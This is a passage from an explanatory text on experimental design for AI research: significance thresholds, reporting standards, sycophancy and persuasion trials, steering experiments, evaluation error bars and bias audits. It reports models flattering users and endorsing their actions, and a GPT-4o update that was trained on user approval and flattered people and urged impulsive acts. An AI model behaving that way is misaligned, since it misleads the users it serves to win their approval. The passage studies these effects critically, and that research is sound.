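One contentious proposal is to require P < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. Its proponents argue that the field is young, that analysts have many choices in how they analyse the data, and that early mistakes could set bad precedents.

Take the median sample of 110 people in the practitioner interviews described earlier. Suppose researchers run 1,000 comparisons of that size, and that in 100 of them AI has a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the upper end of what Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for. In the other 900 it has none. With two-sided tests:

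| Threshold | Real effects found | False positives | Share of findings that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 55 | 45 | 45% |
| 0.005 | 23 | 4 or 5 | 16% |

The stricter threshold makes a published finding much more trustworthy, but the trials now miss 77 of the 100 real effects instead of 45. It also makes the significant estimates more exaggerated. With 55 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.55 standard deviations to be significant at 0.005, so every trial that detects the true effect of 0.4 overestimates it by more than a third.

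Larger samples would solve both problems. Detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80 per cent power takes about 100 people per group at a significance threshold of 0.05. At 0.005 it takes about 170 per group, or 340 in all, which is three times the median sample size. Kelly and colleagues warn that a trial with 30 people per group has less than 20 per cent power to detect an effect of this size. That is true at their threshold of 0.005, where the power is about 9 per cent, but at 0.05 it is about 33 per cent.

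Very small trials can't pass a strict significance threshold, whatever their results. In the Los Alamos pilot, which had five people in each group, the most extreme result possible was for every AI user to succeed and every control to fail. Chance alone would produce that split once in 252 assignments, which gives a two-sided P value of 0.008. Trials that randomise tasks can reach lower P values with few people, but passing even a strict threshold doesn't show that other people would benefit in the same way. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, reports a randomised study with five participants and 20 published papers, in which AI agents helped researchers to reproduce the papers' computations faster and to recover better from obstacles.

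Several of the field's best-known results would also fail. These P values are two-sided approximations from the published intervals, standard errors and effect sizes:

| Result | P value |
| --- | --- |
| Experienced developers took 19% longer with AI | 0.03 |
| Developers at three companies completed 26% more tasks with Copilot | 0.01 |
| Engineers who learned a library with AI scored lower on a quiz | 0.01 |
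| Kenyan clinicians' notes had more appropriate diagnoses with AI Consult | 0.0004 |

Only the Kenyan result passes the strict threshold, and it is the one where physicians sometimes graded text that the model had helped to write. Such a threshold makes a chance finding less likely, but it doesn't correct for a bad measure.

Kelly and colleagues allow a looser threshold than 0.005 for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The exception for large trials is odd, because a trial of that size already has 80 per cent power at 0.005 to detect an effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. They also advise treating P values as a continuous measure of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". For trials of ordinary size, this is more useful than a cut-off.

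The 0.005 threshold makes sense when a company claims that its product makes workers faster, because a false positive could lead customers to waste a lot of money. In a trial of dangerous misuse, the threshold has the same problem as OpenAI's correction. It is more useful to check whether the interval excludes an effect large enough to be alarming.

### What the reporting standards leave out

Medicine has had reporting standards for decades. For randomised trials, the current versions are CONSORT 2025 for results and SPIRIT 2025 for protocols. Their AI extensions, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, date from 2020, so they build on earlier versions and predate ChatGPT. Kelly and colleagues describe what the extensions add. The table also includes STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting benchmark results.

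| Standard | What it requires | What it lacks for trials of changing models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CONSORT 2025 | A full account of a trial's design, conduct and results | Items specific to AI, such as model versions and prompts |
| SPIRIT-AI | A protocol stating the AI's intended use, its input data, the interface and the plan for updates | Guidance for open-ended use outside medicine |
| CONSORT-AI | 14 further items, covering the algorithm's version, training data, updates and how people used it | Guidance for systems that change often, and for use outside medicine |
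| STREAM | 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, including model version, active safeguards, elicitation and how results affected decisions | Full criteria for trials with people |

The medical extensions cover updates, but Kelly and colleagues think they still assume a fairly static product with a clinical purpose. If a hospital's image-reading program changes version once during a trial, the report can name both versions. But a chatbot may change several times without notice, and researchers can't report information that the provider never released. Chatbot trials therefore have to use logs of prompts and answers as a partial substitute for version numbers.

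In an appendix to STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice for trials with people. They want researchers to explain how they chose the task and recruited the sample, what effects the trial could detect, how they prevented cheating, and what training in AI the participants had. A researcher planning a trial today would need to combine CONSORT for the trial, STREAM for the model, and parts of Kelly and colleagues' guidelines for the interaction between participants and the model.

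### How much has to stay secret

Full disclosure can be dangerous when the task is a step towards a weapon. OpenAI withheld most of its questions and its marking schemes for this reason. The risk also limited the size of the trial, because each new participant learns something about creating biological threats. Researchers who use harmless stand-in tasks, as in the laboratory trial, can publish more and recruit more people, though these tasks may not be perfect substitutes for the dangerous ones.

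McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include its statement in their report. Developers could also tell that body in advance which results would change their conclusion about the model's risk. This is better than asking the public to trust the company, but readers still have to trust the independent body, and other scientists can't check its judgement.

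Commercial secrecy is harder to justify. A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result, and McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They complain that developers' model reports often omit basic details of method. They mention a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons, which Anthropic described in its report on the Claude 4 models. They say such a trial can be valuable, but less so if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

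Readers need to know at least how long participants had and what kind of work they did. A finding of no uplift after two hours of writing answers is much less reassuring than the same finding after two months in a laboratory. STREAM already requires developers to report the time and resources they gave to people who took a benchmark for comparison with a model, and this rule would be easy to apply to trials. OpenAI's 2024 report shows that such reporting is possible even for a dangerous subject. It withheld most of the questions but disclosed that sessions lasted up to five hours and that the median participant finished in about three. Publishing the time limit, the number of dropouts, the model version and the exact P values would not help someone make a weapon.

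## Randomising how a model behaves towards people

Most of the trials so far compare people who have an AI with people who don't. Researchers can instead give everyone a model and randomise how it behaves, for example whether it flatters or criticises, or whether it tells stories or cites facts. The Turkish mathematics trial partly did this, since two of its groups used GPT-4 with different instructions.

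### Setting the behaviour

The easiest way to set a model's behaviour is to write instructions in its system prompt. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

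A second method is to train the model further. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. They also trained a "reward model" to predict which reply would be most persuasive. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

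A third method, steering, changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a list of numbers v that they could add at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λv

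Kirk and colleagues trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had one "relationship-seeking" reply, which expressed emotion, claimed human experiences or showed a personal interest in the user, and one cool, formal reply. Training adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The multiplier λ sets the dose of v. They used five doses, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

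Steering also makes it harder for participants to change their own treatment. Someone who gets a formal chatbot can ask it to talk like a friend. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. But they ran this test at doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial, and the unsteered Llama shifted as much as the instructed models. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't give outsiders for their leading models.

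### Checking what changed

A manipulation check tests whether the treatment changed what the researchers meant it to change. Before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people talk to the steered model and rate it on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. These ratings rose steadily with the dose, while ratings of coherence showed no significant linear trend. Without the second result, it would be harder to tell whether people who disliked the coldest version did so just because it made less sense.

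A treatment can pass this check and still change other things. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model on standard benchmarks, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. So if people become attached to the warmer versions, the cause may be warmth, flattery or both. The warmer versions also seemed to remember people better, even when they had no memory of earlier conversations.

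The same problem affects comparisons of text and voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text ChatGPT with a neutral voice version and an emotionally engaging one. An automated classifier rated about 47 per cent of the text version's messages as empathetic, against 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. A difference between the text and voice groups could therefore come from hearing a voice or from what the voice said.

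When changing one trait of a model also changes others, researchers can hold some traits constant, for instance by requiring replies of equal length. They can also measure and report the unwanted changes. The most informative approach is to vary traits such as warmth and flattery separately, so that some people get a warm model that disagrees with them and others get a cold one that flatters them.

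### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments to see how such endorsement affects people.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from an online forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. The readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that approved of what they had done or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

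| Experiment | People | Flattery's effect on feeling in the right | Flattery's effect on willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with two tones of reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with two supposed authors | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read, so one conversation changes their minds less. The effect on willingness to repair a real conflict was still negative, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.75 to −0.22.

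It is harder to say how much of the difference flattery caused, because the other model was instructed to disapprove of whatever the person had done. Suppose people's willingness to repair would be 5.0 after a neutral model, 4.9 after flattery and 5.4 after disapproval. The measured effect would be −0.5, although flattery accounted for only a fifth of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so the live experiment roughly compares today's chatbots with a disapproving one that few companies would sell.

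Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic models distort people's judgment. The evidence for this is stronger in the imagined disputes, where outside readers had blamed the person the participant imagined being. For the live conversations, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had judged who was at fault, so some people who decided not to apologise may have been right. The live experiment also excluded about half the people it recruited, mainly because they had no sufficiently similar conflict to discuss, and it measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

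### Varying two things at once

The first two experiments were factorial, meaning they varied more than one thing and used every combination. The first crossed approval or disapproval with a warm or machine-like tone, giving four groups. The second crossed approval or disapproval with a statement that the reply came from a person or from an AI, although AI had generated all the replies.

A factorial design uses each participant twice. Suppose N people divide evenly among the four groups, and each score has variance σ². To estimate the effect of flattery, researchers compare the half who got it with the half who did not:

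variance of the effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

This is the same precision as a trial of flattery alone, and the same people provide an equally precise estimate of the effect of tone. An interaction is the difference between flattery's effect in a warm tone and its effect in a machine-like one. It uses all four group means, each from only N/4 people:

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

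The estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to estimate it as precisely. Factorial trials therefore need fewer people to find which factors matter than to find how those factors combine.

Factorial designs can rule out some explanations of an effect. If people had accepted the flattery because it sounded friendly, a machine-like tone should have weakened its effect, but tone had no significant effect on how people judged the dispute. The supposed author had no significant effect either. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but its verdict influenced them about as much. Labelling replies as written by AI therefore seems unlikely to protect anyone. However, the interaction estimates are imprecise. Judging by the published intervals, each has a margin of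 error of roughly half a point, so tone could change the effect of flattery somewhat without these trials detecting it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues applied the same logic on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved ratings by 8.3 points on average.

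| What the researchers varied | Change in persuasive effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message by it | +2.9 |
| Choosing each reply with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant |

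The reward model and the fine-tuning formed a two-by-two design and showed no significant interaction. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 points, matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need a leading model. The small effect of tailoring also matters because many people fear that AI will persuade by targeting individuals.

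The figure for computing power is less secure than the others. People were randomly assigned to models, but model size could not be randomised, and larger models differ from smaller ones in other ways too. To address this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models identical conversational training, and still found a gain of 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

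Hackenburg and colleagues also randomised which of eight strategies the model used. Telling the model to use facts worked best. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing" (a technique that campaigners use on doorsteps), worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. They argue that models persuade largely by supplying a lot of information.

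This is plausible, but random assignment shows only that the instruction to use facts made the model more persuasive. The number of claims was measured afterwards, not assigned, and the same instruction may also have made the model sound more confident or write at greater length. With only eight strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. A better test would randomise the number of claims while keeping length and tone the same. It should also vary the claims' accuracy, because the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

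A model's persuasiveness is easier to interpret when compared with people's. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and others compared AI with ordinary people recruited online, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI out-persuaded the experts, which is stronger evidence of its ability than outperforming unmotivated volunteers would be. But everyone communicated by text, so the debaters couldn't use their voice or physical presence. A model can also write faster and at greater length than a person can type, and researchers have to limit both speed and length before they can attribute its success to better arguments.

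### A month of conversations

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, studied effects that take longer to appear. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, personal or non-personal), making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

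The paper's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. The trial did not randomise how much people used it, so this finding is a correlation and is no stronger evidence of cause than a correlation from a study without randomisation. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

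Loneliness and socialising also fell slightly on average over the month. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The effects of voice and conversation type should be more reliable, because the trial assigned both at random. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who had personal conversations were 0.03 points lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot. However, the assigned version changed daily use, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice, and adjusting for something that the treatment changed can bring back the bias that randomisation removed.

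Suppose that half of the participants are talkative and score 2.6 for loneliness, while the other half are reserved and score 2.0. Voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone talk for two minutes longer:

| | Text | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved people (loneliness 2.0) | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Talkative people (loneliness 2.6) | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |

Among people who talk for five minutes, the text users are all talkative and the voice users are all reserved, so voice appears to reduce loneliness by 0.6 points even though it has no effect on it.

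The real adjustment could matter just as much. In a regression of this kind, the unadjusted difference between two groups is roughly the adjusted difference plus the coefficient for use times the difference in use. If the published coefficient of 0.03 for use is per minute, removing the adjustment changes the engaging voice's estimated effect on loneliness from a reduction of 0.03 points to an increase of about 0.02 (−0.03 + 0.03 × 1.8), though both figures are tiny. The clearest randomised result is that people chose to spend about 40 per cent longer each day with the engaging voice than with text.

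Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing groups as assigned. In their main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to the steered Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance set the dose of relationship-seeking, whether the conversations were emotional or political, and whether the model remembered earlier ones. The main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cold ones:

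| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

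The interval for emotional health runs only from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so this null result, unlike that of the biology laboratory trial, rules out all but very small effects of warmth over a month. It doesn't rule out an effect of using a chatbot, since both groups used one.

The appeal of warmth faded over repeated sessions. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of each week increased, and more steeply with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may partly be ordinary regret at an ending.

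Participants could also spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model before it shut down, which served as a check on their self-reports. Overall, 44 per cent did, with no significant difference between the warm and cold groups. Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one more showed falling enjoyment and rising attachment, counting any fall and any rise, however small. There is good evidence that warmth increases the attachment people report, but weak evidence that it increases the attachment they show in their behaviour.

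Testing five doses showed that engagement and attachment both peaked at +0.5 and fell at +1. A trial with only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median commercial model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Companies routinely run randomised trials of model behaviour. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to a new version or the existing one and compares how they respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which such a test went wrong.

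In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update did well in standard tests of behaviour, and in an A/B test a small number of users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the old version.

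OpenAI's A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which are poor proxies for whether a model gives good advice. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that randomisation failed or that the sample was too small, and users probably did prefer the new version. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, so a test based on ratings would favour a flattering model even when the model made people less willing to apologise.

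OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for the update, and then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If training teaches a model to win approval at the expense of honesty, the model will score better on a test that measures approval.

A longer test might not have helped. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions lost much of their advantage over a month but were still ahead at the end. OpenAI also recognised the problem within two days of the full release, so it can't have developed too slowly for a short test to catch. The test needed to measure a different outcome, such as how often the model endorsed a plan that independent judges considered harmful. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

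### Consent, and harms that nobody can assign

Participants can't give fully informed consent to a trial of flattery without spoiling it, because someone who knows that the model may be flattering them will discount what it says. Researchers therefore usually get consent to a general description of the study and explain the rest in a debriefing. Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end that chance had decided whether the model agreed with them, and that its verdict was not a real judgement of what they had done. They also restricted the live conversations to fairly minor conflicts. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button for ending a conversation and reporting harm, and at the end provided information about relationships with AI.

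A debriefing doesn't necessarily undo the effect. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in their political opinions. Researchers could measure participants' opinions again after the debriefing and correct any false claims the model had made. This matters more as models become more persuasive, because a successful experiment leaves more people with opinions that a researcher chose for them.

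Company tests affect many more people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the update, so a test on one user in a thousand would involve half a million people. OpenAI's account of the update doesn't mention asking users in the A/B test for consent. OpenAI now plans to let volunteers try some versions before release. These users will have consented, but they may be unusually keen on AI and will know they are using something new.

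Some harms are too serious or too rare to study with this kind of trial. News reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to delusions and suicide. No ethics board should let researchers assign vulnerable people to a model expected to make them worse, and a trial of healthy volunteers would probably miss the effect. Suppose flattery causes a serious breakdown in one user in 10,000 each month. A trial that gave 1,000 people a flattering model for a month would expect to see 0.1 cases, while 500 million users would have 50,000 breakdowns in the same time. Years of companionship are just as hard to assign at random, because few people would let chance choose their companion for that long.

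Researchers can still run randomised trials without giving anyone a more harmful model than they had before. They could recruit heavy users of a companion chatbot and assign half of them to a less flattering version, or to reminders to take a break. A company that has decided to fix a problem could randomise the order in which users get the fix, then compare those who have it with those still waiting. These trials estimate the effect of removing a behaviour, which may differ from the effect of never having encountered it. A person who has confided in a warm chatbot for a year might find a sudden change to a cold one distressing, even if they would have been better off with the cold one from the start.

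## Experiments in which the model is the subject

When the model is the subject, the units are prompts, whole conversations, or runs in which an agent works through a task. A ten-turn conversation counts as one unit, because each reply depends on the ones before it.

### What a reset makes possible

Researchers can restart a model and give it the same prompt in both conditions, which comes close to revealing both potential outcomes. But the model's answers vary from run to run, so each prompt has a success rate in each condition rather than a fixed score.

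Telling a model to check its work might raise its success rate on one problem from 40 to 90 per cent and lower it on another from 80 to 30. The average effect would be zero, and a trial that tested each problem in only one condition could report only that average. With a model, researchers can repeat each problem in both conditions and see that the instruction helps on one and harms on the other. This takes many runs, because with ten in each condition the difference on a single problem has a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points. With 100, it is about 6.

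### More prompts or more runs

The uncertainty in a model's average score comes partly from its varying answers and partly from the choice of prompts. For n prompts with k runs each:

variance of the mean score = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/k)/n

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this by splitting each score into the prompt's own average and a random remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging k runs divides only the remainder's variance by k, while drawing n independent prompts divides both parts by n. With a between-prompt variance of 0.15 and a within-prompt variance of 0.10:

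| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

Doing ten times as many runs cuts the standard error by a fifth if the extra runs repeat the same prompts, and by two thirds if they use new ones.

The calculation assumes that the researchers want to generalise to similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes this "generalized accuracy" from "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the questions in the test. The standard error for benchmark accuracy excludes the between-prompt variance, so with ten runs it is 0.010 instead of 0.040.

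Reporting an uncertainty interval that is too narrow for the claim can make models appear to differ when they don't. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark's published intervals count only the variation between reruns, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

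Reruns still matter, especially for agents, whose early choices affect everything they do later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points might be noise. Their power analysis, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs per task and a gain of 1 point about 36.

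Miller advises researchers not to remove randomness by setting the model's temperature (how random its word choices are) to zero, unless they want to study the model at that setting. For example, a model's success rates on the questions in a true/false test might be spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers a question it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always misses one it used to get right 40 per cent of the time. The variance within each prompt disappears, but the variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the prompts cannot reduce it. In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs.

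### The same prompts for both versions

Researchers comparing two models, or one model under two conditions, should give both the same prompts. As in a crossover trial, the difficulty of each prompt then largely cancels out:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Pairing also makes reruns much more valuable. Take two versions with the variances above, and let their success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. With 100 prompts per version, the standard error of the difference is:

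| | One run each | Ten runs each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts for each version | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| Same prompts for both | 0.048 | 0.022 |

Pairing, which compares models on the same prompts, removes most of the variation between prompts. Most of the remaining variation is between runs, and averaging over reruns can reduce it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of variation across many pairs of models and found this pattern to be typical. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems need to differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

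Even paired tests need a lot of questions. In an example Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference with 80 per cent power takes 969 independent questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) adds that the usual formula tends to make error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

Many questions concern the same passage or translate the same problem, so they are clustered, like pupils in a class, rather than independent. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on a set of mathematics problems in ten languages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of the score on 100 school mathematics problems was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24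 when they came from ten. An experimenter who can generate thousands of variants of one question may think the sample is large when it is effectively very small.

### Crossing every condition, or only some

If there are few conditions, researchers can cross them by running every prompt under every combination of conditions. For example, putting each of 40 names on each of 12 job applications makes 480 versions, which a model can judge cheaply. Every name appears on the same 12 applications, so no name is attached to better applications than another.

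The number of combinations soon becomes too large. Suppose an auditor asks a model to rank four applicants, and varies the ethnic group each name suggests, the quality of each application and its place in the list. There are 24 ways to place the groups and 24 ways to place the quality levels, or 576 lists. A Graeco-Latin square balances all three factors with four lists. Here the letters are groups and the numbers are quality levels:

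| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 | D4 |
| List 2 | B3 | A4 | D1 | C2 |
| List 3 | C4 | D3 | A2 | B1 |
| List 4 | D2 | C1 | B4 | A3 |

Each group appears once in each place and once at each quality level, so a preference for strong applications or early places doesn't favour any group. The square can't show whether quality matters more for one group than another, because that would need more of the 576 combinations. With dozens of factors, researchers can draw a combination at random for each prompt. This gives unbiased estimates of each factor's average effect, but they are less precise than those from a balanced design.

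Crossing every factor can also waste money. Messing studied a safety benchmark in which AI models grade other models' answers. Using three wordings of the grading instructions and three graders cost nine times as much as using one of each, and cut the standard error by 49 per cent. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as using one of each, and cut the standard error by only a further 5 per cent. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot to find which factors matter.

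### Changing only the name

In a well-known experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that differed in whether the name sounded Black or White. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for jobs in real American advertisements. The two applications in each pair were identical except for the name, and the models were asked whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

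GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It treated both applicants alike in the other 94 per cent of pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

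Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training of their models reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the experiment randomised names, not training methods, and one old model isn't enough to establish a trend. They also used only one wording of the instructions. The intervals are narrow because there are so many pairs, but they don't account for how the results might change if an employer phrased the request differently.

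An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, varying whether they asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings, and used Graeco-Latin squares for some of the rankings.

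None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The researchers had fixed in advance how large an effect would matter, which makes this null result more informative than most. On a five-point scale, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher in hiring, and the researchers could rule out an advantage as large as the 0.090 in the earlier study. For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the published one in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

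Vohra and Ravikiran found that an applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic effect they measured. The first applicant gained 0.11 of a place on average. A side test with reworded instructions seemed to show a large penalty of 0.32 points for Black-sounding names, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. In the side test's subset, the two groups' names were on different applications, an error that name-swapping is supposed to prevent, and the applications with Black-sounding names had scored lower even with the original wording.

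The two audits' results may be compatible. The audits have only one model in common, Qwen3.5, which favoured Black-sounding names by 1 point in Gao and colleagues' audit. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged five models, which could hide a gap in one. Results from other audits differ more sharply. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which models gave Black women the worst advice across 42 prompt templates, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which models favoured White women in hiring and pay. Names are also a limited test of bias, since they may suggest social class as well as race, and some models treat people differently because of their dialect alone. An employer should therefore audit the exact model, instructions and format it plans to use.

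### Blind votes on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compares models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a famous company, unless they recognise a model's style. Arena chooses the two models at random, but not with equal probabilities. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, says that new and leading models may appear more often and that the scoring corrects for this.

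Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has one level of strength. On the usual scale, a model that leads by d points should win this share of votes:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

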